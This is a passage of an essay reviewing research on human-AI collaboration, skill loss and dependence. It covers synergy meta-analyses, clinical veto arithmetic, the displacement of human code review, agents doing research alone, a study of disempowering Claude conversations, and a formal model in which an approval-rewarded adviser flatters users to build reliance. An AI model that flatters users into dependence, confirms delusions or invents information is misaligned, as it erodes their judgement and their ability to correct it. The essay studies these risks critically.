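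Whether a person is autonomous therefore depends on facts she may find hard to discover: how she came to trust the system, whether she could have noticed it changing her, who can alter it without her agreement, and what would happen if she stopped using it. How heavily she relies on it tells us very little. A farmer who consulted an AI about every furrow could satisfy all four accounts, while one who asked it a single question a year could still be unfree by Pettit's standard if the answer decided whether she kept her land and the provider could change that answer at will.

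## Whether people still improve the results of joint work

A farmer who can check her AI adviser will sometimes overrule it. If overruling it usually reduces her harvest, competition will push her to stop, much as it pushed Butler's mill owner to replace his looms. Firms would likewise face pressure to remove people who make the results of joint work worse, and full collaboration with AI would then be temporary.

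Augmentation means a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the two together must do better than either alone. Augmentation matters to a worker deciding whether to use AI, while synergy matters to an employer who already has the AI and is deciding whether to keep the worker.

### Chess teams

After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people play with a computer's help. These teams became known as centaurs, after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse. In 2005, a tournament admitted champions, computers and mixed teams. *The centaur programmer* (2023) recounts that the computers beat the champions, as people expected, but the mixed teams unexpectedly beat the computers.

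Shoresh (2024) reports in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs, teams of people and chess programs, outperformed the best people and the best machines in a series of tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The human players said they had worked out where they were better than their program, even though it was stronger than any human overall. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, Kasparov thought that skill at managing several programs could make up for being a weaker chess player.

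The human share of the work then shrank. At first people chose the strategy and the program calculated the tactics. As programs improved, according to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), people moved towards "quality control", checking that the program's moves fitted their plan. This check is worth little once the program plans better than the person. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* warns against calling centaur chess simply a success or a failure, because the tournament evidence suggests that programs replaced some of what players did and complemented the rest. Finding out whether people still improve the results would require comparing a team with the same program playing alone. Victories over grandmasters don't show this, since a modern program would win those games without human help.

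Shoresh also built artificial centaurs, each of which chose between the moves of a program that imitates human play and those of a chess engine that had learned by playing against itself. The results suggest that even a much weaker player could in principle improve the team, but only if the team could recognise the positions in which the weaker player was right.

### What experiments show on average

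In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled experiments on joint work by people and generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents did most of the work, following a plan the researchers had registered in advance, and they update the meta-analysis as new studies appear. For the edition of 26 October 2026, the agents started from 1,759 records found through two databases and twelve earlier reviews. They followed citations forwards and backwards from every paper that qualified, which yielded 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 of these after screening titles and abstracts, and 420 after a full review.

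Papers had to be in English, be peer-reviewed and report an experiment that measured people's performance both alone and with AI. An agent then recorded the average scores, their spread, the number of participants, and features such as the type of task and who did which part of it. This produced 1,955 comparisons. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Another agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes in the 30 papers it examined. These checks are small, and models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

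The results are in units of Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.5 means that one group scored about 5 marks more than the other on average. Dividing by the spread lets researchers pool exam marks with measures such as error rates or completion times.

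On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), which is augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, also measured the AI alone. In these, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18), so there was no synergy.

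The second figure is less secure than the first. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, it shrank to −0.20 but stayed clearly negative. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the teams, because they have to beat the higher of two measured scores, and that score is sometimes higher because of luck. This makes the standard a little too high, which matters most where the person and the AI are about equally good. The experiments also varied a great deal, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

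AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were, mostly in tasks that required choosing between options. Both augmentation and synergy were greater when people and AI did different parts of the work. Augmentation was also greater when the AI gave explanations, and workers recruited through crowdwork sites benefited less than other participants. The researchers treat these findings as exploratory because they tested many features of the experiments, and those features overlap. For example, an experiment that divides the work sensibly may also be better designed in other ways.

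Their earlier analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It found a similar gain over people alone (*g* = 0.64) and a similar loss against the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cautioned that these figures might not apply to current systems, since many came from simple programs that sort items into categories. The newer analysis weakens that objection because it uses almost entirely different studies, but it doesn't remove it, because models improve while studies go through peer review.

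The 2024 analysis also found that when people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they were correct 90% of the time. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, the human made the final decision.

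If this pattern holds, a person can go from helping to hindering without getting any worse at the task, just because the AI has become better at it than she is.

### The arithmetic of a veto

The simplest form of joint work is for AI to answer a yes-or-no question and for a person to accept the answer or reverse it. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *p* the share of its wrong answers that the person reverses, and *q* the share of its right answers that she reverses. The accuracy of the team is then:

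*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*p*

The first part is the right answers she leaves alone, and the second is the wrong answers she corrects. The team beats the AI only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, so (1 − *a*)*p* must exceed *aq*. Put another way:

*p* ÷ *q* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

Suppose the planning office's system decides 1,000 applications and gets 900 of them right, so *a* = 0.9. To improve the results, the clerk must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If she catches half of the 100 errors but reverses 10% of the right decisions, she corrects 50 and spoils 90, and accuracy falls to 86%. If she reverses only 3% of the right decisions, she corrects 50 and spoils 27, and accuracy rises to 92.3%. If the system is 99% accurate, the ratio has to exceed 99. There are then only ten errors, and if she corrects five, she can spoil at most four of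 the 990 right decisions and still improve the results.

Even a clerk who improves the results may cost more than her employer will pay. If she spends ten minutes on each file, reading all 1,000 takes about 167 hours and prevents a net 23 errors, or about one for every seven hours of work. That is worthwhile if the errors would cause roofs to collapse, but perhaps not if they would only put skylights in the wrong place.

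Human review is more useful if the system can identify its doubtful decisions. Suppose it passes the clerk 100 files, of which it got only 60 right, and issues the other 900 itself. The careless clerk, who reverses half of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, now corrects 20 and spoils 6. She would raise accuracy from 90% to 91.4% in a tenth of the time it took her to review everything, which lowered accuracy to 86%. This assumes that she judges doubtful files as well as ordinary ones. She also never sees the 60 errors among the other 900 files.

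Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general result that includes the same condition. Synergy also requires a second condition, which ensures that the team beats the person alone. They then examine seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and gave a final diagnosis. The published counts are enough to calculate *p* and *q* if a final diagnosis that differs from the AI's answer counts as a reversal.

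| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | *p* | *q* | *p* ÷ *q* | Ratio needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
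| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |

Synergy appeared in the three studies where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with, but not in the four where the AI was ahead. This matches the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts only partly fit this explanation. The radiologists who read knee scans reversed two-thirds of the AI's errors, a larger share than the endoscopists who examined colorectal lesions did. They failed to achieve synergy because they also reversed a fifth of its right answers, so they may have trusted it too little.

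To improve on an AI with 90% accuracy, a group would need a ratio above 9, and every group in the table had a ratio below 8. Clinicians might still improve on such a system, since they might overrule it less often if they knew how accurate it was, but they would have to become much more selective about when they did so.

### Shared mistakes

A second opinion is useful only where it differs from the first. Suppose a clerk and an AI system are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of cases and they disagree on 32%. Someone who could always tell which of them was right when they disagreed would be right on 96% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, where 1 means they always fail together, both are wrong on 16.8% of cases and they disagree on only 6.4%. The same person would then be right on at most 83.2%.

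*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents a model in which no rule for combining the two partners' answers and confidence levels can beat the better partner once the correlation between their errors passes a threshold. Beyond that threshold, the partners disagree mostly when neither has strong evidence, so their confidence no longer indicates whom to believe. The threshold falls as the number of possible answers rises.

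They tested the model on about 4,000 pairings of a person and an AI system that sorted the same photographs into 16 categories. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while those above it gained 0.3%, which was indistinguishable from zero. Gains were also larger when one partner was much better than the other at knowing when it was right. An AI system that is confident about everything is therefore a poor partner, even if it is usually correct.

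The exact threshold is less reliable than the general point. The simple formula, which sets the threshold roughly equal to the partners' accuracy, holds only when both partners are a little better than chance. The paper also claims that nearly perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors, whereas extending the formula that far would imply the opposite. The bounds apply only to combining finished answers. Two partners who argue may reach an answer that neither had at the start, as an architect might when a poor AI drawing gives her a better idea.

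Guo and colleagues suspect that most pairs of people and AI are above the threshold because they learned from similar material. The order of work can add to the problem. A clerk who reads the system's draft before forming her own view is likely to miss what it missed. The clinicians in the seven studies gave their own diagnosis first, and Campagner and colleagues recommend this to keep people's judgement active. Working in this order takes longer, so an employer in a hurry will be tempted to drop it.

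### Learning when to trust the AI

People may do badly in these experiments because they get little chance to learn when to overrule the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants received this feedback.

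The estimated effect of joint work, compared with the better partner working alone, was slightly positive when participants received feedback (*g* = 0.12) and negative when they did not (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI explained its answers. The estimate there was 0.30 with feedback, though still uncertain, and clearly negative without it (−0.31). An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, so explanations may help only people who have seen how often they are wrong.

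This is a good reason not to treat the average loss as permanent. But the positive figure for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 comparisons. None of the studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants, so the difference could have another cause.

In three studies that published results for each case, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals to go by. If the clerk learns to accept every decision, *p* and *q* are both zero and the team is exactly as accurate as the AI. She no longer does any harm, but her employer gains no accuracy by keeping her unless she learns which answers to reject.

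People can learn whether their decisions were right more easily in some jobs than in others. A programmer can often see within minutes that her change has broken something. A planning clerk who wrongly refuses a loft extension may never find out, because nobody builds the loft and the neighbours have nothing to complain about.

### Code review

Software development provides evidence from ordinary work with deadlines. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a submitted code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

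The company came close to the target in the tenth month. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. They did this mostly without working extra days or splitting work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

Reviewers could not keep up as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later had to undo or repair did not rise.

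This could mean that much of the human review had added little, or that the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch. A count of reversed changes includes only faults that somebody noticed, and some faults take years to appear. The count also doesn't measure how much colleagues learn about the code by reviewing it. He and colleagues did not vary the amount of review, so they cannot say what it contributed. They do show that a company under pressure to produce more let much of its code review pass from people to AI, and that its main measure of success gave it no reason to stop this.

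The same thing seems to be happening in public code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got these changes through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same as before coding agents. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, though weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap.

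Review by other people dropped most clearly among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation. The share of their changes that someone else reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to less than 30%. Their rate was already low before they had agents, so some of the difference between them and other contributors reflects who they are, but the later fall is harder to explain that way.

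### Research that agents ran alone

People can contribute by directing work as well as by reviewing it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when nobody directs the work. They gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

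The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas close to the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They used less than half of their model budget and stopped with hours left, although the papers didn't meet the agents' own standard.

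The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never accepted one. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. A human colleague reading the same criticism might have told them to start again. The agents therefore needed human help more in deciding what to do about errors than in spotting them.

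The test was small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults, so the problem was not confined to one model. But Kirgis and colleagues did not test a person working with the agents, so the results don't show how much a person would have added. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

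King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, also thinks that human scientists are still better at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. This is his expert judgement and he did not measure it, but he is not sceptical about automation and supports the goal of automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. Anthropic's index is consistent with his view, as it rated none of the company's research work as fully autonomous. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that people should move towards specifying, checking and overseeing the work. Checking looks like the least secure of these roles, because the veto condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves.

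People could remain necessary for setting aims even if AI did everything else better. A clerk can be wrong about whether a loft extension breaks the rules, but residents' wish to keep the character of their street is not a prediction that AI could make more accurately. Replacing their aim with another would change what counts as a good result. But a firm needs very few people to set its aims, and competition gives it no reason to consult the rest.

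## Whether people keep their own judgement, skills and values

People who set the aims of joint work contribute something only if those aims are their own. In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, builds on Kulveit and colleagues' work but argues that people could gradually lose the habits of thinking, deciding and caring for one another even if AI always acted in their best interests. In his account, once AI makes better decisions than people do, those who still decide for themselves will get worse results, so most people will stop, and their abilities will weaken through disuse.

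Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to make decisions for someone it considers incapable. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, even while she was touring the world. The comparison supports only half of the argument, because Spears lost the authority to decide but kept her judgement. In 2021 she told the court that she wanted her life back. Krook's prediction about skills is nearly the opposite, that people may lose the ability to decide while keeping the right to do so.

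Krook also considers the reply that handing over decisions is often wise. He cites an insurance study in which Waymo's self-driving cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers did, which is a good reason to let the car drive. But he imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. Besides driving, that car decides for her how much risk the party is worth.

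His argument includes at least four claims that researchers can test:

- People who let AI do a task become worse at doing it alone.
- They also become less willing to try.
- They hand over personal and moral decisions as well as technical work.
- Reliance feeds itself, because people who have stopped practising need more help.

Krook's evidence is fairly thin. He relies partly on a survey by Microsoft researchers, in which 319 office workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically. But these are their own impressions, and it can be sensible to think less about work that a reliable tool does well. Krook is also writing about AI far more capable than people, so current studies can only show whether the process has begun.

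### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude users is the largest test so far of whether people hand over personal decisions. It covers 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and looks for all three parts of situational disempowerment, which are distorted beliefs, distorted value judgements and distorted actions. For example, if someone is considering a plan to clear a forest, an AI system might convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland, pressure her without her noticing into ranking economic needs above protecting it, or misstate her view of the plan.

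A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured whether a conversation could have one of these effects, which they call "disempowerment potential". A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user who regretted following the advice.

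| What could be distorted | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

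The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. Its figures are probably too low, because people who regret a decision don't always tell the AI, and others may never realise that they were misled.

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. These rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people are affected. A small number of people probably have many such conversations, but if they were spread evenly, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 20% chance of at least one that year.

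The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. This supports Krook's claim that some people hand over personal decisions. Some users asked for the exact words to send romantic partners, and the AI also told them how many hours to wait before sending each message. Others asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and accepted the AI's answer. Several people who had sent messages the AI wrote regretted it immediately, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me". When conversations concerned users' beliefs, the AI more often agreed with what they already suspected than made something up.

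The ratings are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is an easy test on a four-level scale. A rater who marked every conversation "mild" would pass whenever the human chose anything but "severe". The study also has no comparison group. Friends may call someone's boyfriend a narcissist on equally little evidence, and nobody knows how often they do.

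Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole increase. Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, around then, but the rise was spread over several months. People may have grown more willing to confide in the AI. Or, as models made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The data can't show which of these explanations is right.

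Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them than to the average conversation. Approval was also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values. This is probably because people who regret sending a message know that something went wrong, while people who have come to believe a conspiracy theory think the AI helped them. Some of the extra approval may be harmless, since a person in distress may be grateful for a direct answer that was in fact good. Sharma and colleagues also accept that people may want to defer to the AI.

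Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which might prefer low figures. The other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which had already argued that AI would disempower humanity, so they might expect high ones. The results so far apply only to Claude, but the researchers published their rating instructions, so other companies can repeat the study on their own users.

### An adviser that gains from trust

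If people give higher ratings to advice they have stopped questioning, training AI to win approval could make it encourage dependence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) works out when this would happen, using the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

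In the model, the adviser sends one message per round. With probability *ε* the user does what it recommends, and otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. So *ε* measures her reliance, from 0 (she ignores the adviser) to 1 (she always obeys). It changes from one round to the next:

new *ε* = (1 − *δ*) × *ε* + *η* × (1 − *ε*)

Here *η* is how strongly a message builds dependence, for instance through flattery, and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. Each message has less effect as *ε* rises, because the user has less independence left to lose.

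The adviser is rewarded only with the user's approval. In each round it can give a plain answer, which builds no dependence, or a flattering one, which is slightly less useful and costs *c* in approval. But users who rely on the adviser also rate the same answer more highly, which adds *α* × *ε* to its approval in every round. Finally, *γ* is the adviser's patience, or how much approval in the next round counts compared with approval now. Oberman proves that building dependence can pay only if:

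*γ* > *c* ÷ (*α* × *η* + *c* × (1 − *δ*))

Suppose *α* is 1, *c* and *η* are both 0.1, and reliance never fades. The threshold for *γ* is then 0.5. The first flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 and raises reliance from 0 to 0.1, which gains the adviser an extra 0.1 in every later round. If *γ* is 0.45, those later gains have a present value of about 0.08, so the best policy is to always answer plainly. If *γ* is 0.55, their present value is about 0.12, so flattery is better at first. The adviser flatters twice, which raises reliance to 0.19, and then stops because a third flattering message would gain too little. If *γ* is 0.9, the formula implies 21 flattering messages in a row, after which the user follows the advice 89% of the time.

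Oberman measures a user's power by what she can guarantee for herself, whatever the adviser recommends. For example, a user might choose in each round between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one she values at 0. Alone, she would always choose the hard task. If her reliance is 0.89, she can guarantee herself an average of only 0.11, because a hostile adviser could recommend the easy task every time. With a kind adviser who recommends the hard task, she would lose nothing in practice, but she could still guarantee only 0.11 because she could not resist if the advice changed. Oberman's measure therefore quantifies Pettit's objection to the kindly master.

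A safety check on the day someone starts using an assistant can therefore miss the problem completely, because their reliance is zero that day and no single message afterwards has to look alarming. The length of the relationship matters more. In another of Oberman's examples, each flattering message builds dependence more slowly (*η* = 0.01) and the adviser is very patient (*γ* = 0.95). The adviser never gains by flattering the user if the system wipes its memory and the user's reliance returns to zero every 15 rounds, but it does gain if this happens every 16 rounds.

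The exact numbers mean little outside the model, and nobody has measured *α* or *η* for a real assistant. The higher approval that Sharma and colleagues found fits Oberman's assumption that reliance raises approval, but they didn't measure reliance and approval in the same people over time. They also tested one of the programs that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed how common such replies were. So this part of the training didn't seem to push strongly towards dependence, but it didn't prevent it either.

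The model also leaves out how people collaborate well, because Oberman's user can only follow the advice or ignore it. She can't guess from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a better route of her own, though good advisers often help in this way. Her goals also never change, a limitation Oberman leaves to future work. Krook fears that AI would change people's goals, and cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of a superior AI to an adult who can get a three-year-old to do almost anything.

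He also assumes that after years of taking advice, the user could still do as well alone as she could at the start. If her ability declines, wiping the assistant's memory won't restore it.

### Practising with the answers at hand

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when they suddenly lose AI help. They recruited American adults online and asked them to solve fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, that already had the answer to each problem. The researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. All participants could skip problems, and they lost no money for skipping or answering incorrectly.

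In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. Part of the gap came from how the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with an assistant could easily solve three. This removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, so more weak participants probably remained in the AI group.

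The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. Among the 585 people in the final sample, the AI group solved 71% of the last problems and the others 77%. The gap was therefore much smaller but still statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was not. Liu and colleagues then divided the AI group by how people said they had used the assistant:

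| Group | Share of the AI group | Solved alone at the end | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Never had AI | – | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is harmless. The groups' similar scores at the start support that conclusion, but people who ignored the assistant did better than those who never had it. Ignoring it could not have improved their fractions, so they were probably more determined to begin with, and the people who wanted answers may have been less determined. Assuming the assistant had no effect on people who ignored it, the average effect on those who used it was a drop of about seven percentage points.

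A third experiment, on reading comprehension, showed the same general pattern. But these sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short for anyone to forget fractions. A simpler explanation is that the people without AI had just practised on about a dozen problems and many of the others had not. Annoyance at losing the assistant may also explain some of the skipping. The experiments show that AI can take the place of practice and may make people quicker to give up in the short term. Liu and colleagues leave open whether these effects build up over months or years.

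Longer or more realistic studies of learning have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In a small randomised trial from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked professional programmers to learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those given AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster. Screen recordings suggested that people who delegated the work learned less than those who engaged with it. In a 2025 trial by Fan and colleagues with 117 participants, ChatGPT improved people's essays but had no detectable effect on their learning or motivation, although those who used it monitored their own work less.

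In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes found that one study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and that access to AI added roughly a quarter of that gain. The students took the test without AI, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, so a little of their advantage on it may not reflect learning. The benefit went mainly to students who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Students who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

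So far, the effect on learning seems to depend more on what people ask AI for than on whether they have it. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues that suggests the same. Secondary-school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, but a version designed to tutor them reduced the harm. This trial is especially useful because the researchers, not the pupils, chose which kind of help each pupil received.

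When people choose for themselves whether to use AI, it is hard to separate its effects from differences that already existed between them. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Those who asked may have done so because they found the puzzles harder. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, a practice record that looked more like AI use went with slower improvement, but this was not the case for users linked to the teams for two major international contests. Some of these stronger programmers did better without AI after shifting towards that style of practice. The paper's explanation is that contests which forbid AI select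 people who use it to practise more and screen out those who use it to avoid practising.

Nearly all of these studies are about acquiring a skill. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that someone already has, and the evidence for it is weaker. Liu and colleagues describe most earlier work as correlational, including Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies. If doctors do worse without AI after their hospital introduces it, lack of practice is a plausible cause, but their patients or workload may also have changed. A convincing test would randomly assign some experienced people to use AI and measure the whole group's unaided work for a year or more.

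A profession can also lose a skill when too few newcomers learn it. Krook cites Kunst's research on more than 160 countries, which found that technological change since the 1950s had greatly reduced the number of manufacturing jobs in which workers could learn a craft. Older craftsmen kept their skills, but fewer young people had the chance to learn them. Anthropic's smaller share of junior hires could have a similar effect on programming if other companies follow and nobody finds another way to train beginners.

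### Navigating by the stars

Losing a skill often does little harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. Her behaviour has changed, but they don't think she has lost any power. In their view, deskilling disempowers people only when the lost skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters to them or acting on their values. This seems right, though incomplete, and it counts against Krook's tendency to treat every decision that people hand over as a loss of freedom. A sailor who relies on satellite navigation can still choose her destination, and she will probably get there more safely.

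The sailor who navigates by satellite instead of by the stars is an easy case, for reasons that don't apply to every skill. Satellite navigation isn't designed to influence where she goes. If it fails, she can often tell from the coastline or a second receiver, without knowing any astronomy. Not every sailor needs to know how to navigate by the stars, as long as enough people do to teach others and to cope when satellites fail. The same is true of long division and probably of most programming languages. A society should worry about how many people still have such skills, but an individual usually needn't worry about losing them.

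Skills for checking advice are different, because someone who loses them may not notice when she needs them. A person who can no longer estimate whether a figure is plausible, or trace a claim to its source, will find a wrong answer as convincing as a right one. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave higher approval ratings than average, which suggests how this looks in practice. People can share the work of checking to some extent, so a patient doesn't need to check a diagnosis if a second doctor can. But if both doctors learned how to read scans from the same AI, the second doctor's agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right. A whole profession could lose the ability to check while every member believes that a colleague still has it.

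Working out what one values is harder to delegate. An expert can tell a woman that her marriage is making her ill, but not how much the marriage matters to her compared with her health. She learns this partly by making decisions and living with them. If an assistant always tells her who is right and what to write, she may miss that experience. The same applies to Krook's worry about care. An AI may well write a better apology to a woman's brother than she would, but writing it herself would have made her think about what she had done to him.

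People have always taken such questions to friends, parents and priests, and most would say that this improved their judgement. Sharma and colleagues likewise don't consider deference harmful in itself. A good friend often asks questions before offering an opinion, disagrees now and then, and isn't always available. An assistant can ask questions too, and explaining how a quarrel looks from the other side might help someone judge the next one better, just as explanations helped Contractor and Reyes's students. None of the learning trials tested this. They measured work on fractions, code, essays and puzzles, which researchers can mark in a way that they can't mark a person's values.

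Persistence also deserves more protection than most skills, because people need it to recover the others. A programmer who has forgotten a language can relearn it in a few months if she is willing to be slow and make mistakes. If AI has made her less willing, she is less likely to start. The evidence that AI does this is still weak, because Liu and colleagues found a clear difference in skipping in their first experiment but not in their second. If later studies confirm the effect over longer periods, they would be the best support yet for Krook's view that the decline could be hard to reverse.

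## Whether people can limit or reverse their dependence

Recovering a lost skill takes time and persistence, and an employer whose competitors are moving faster may have little time for it. Whether people can limit or reverse their dependence on AI therefore depends partly on what firms, towns and countries can risk doing while others press ahead.

### A game between two firms

The argument that people cannot limit their dependence on AI starts from the competition Ellul described, in which those who refuse a more efficient method fall behind. Firms that adopt AI then let their old skills and procedures decay, because maintaining them costs money and earns nothing. Eventually, giving up AI becomes so expensive that almost nobody can do it, a condition known as lock-in.

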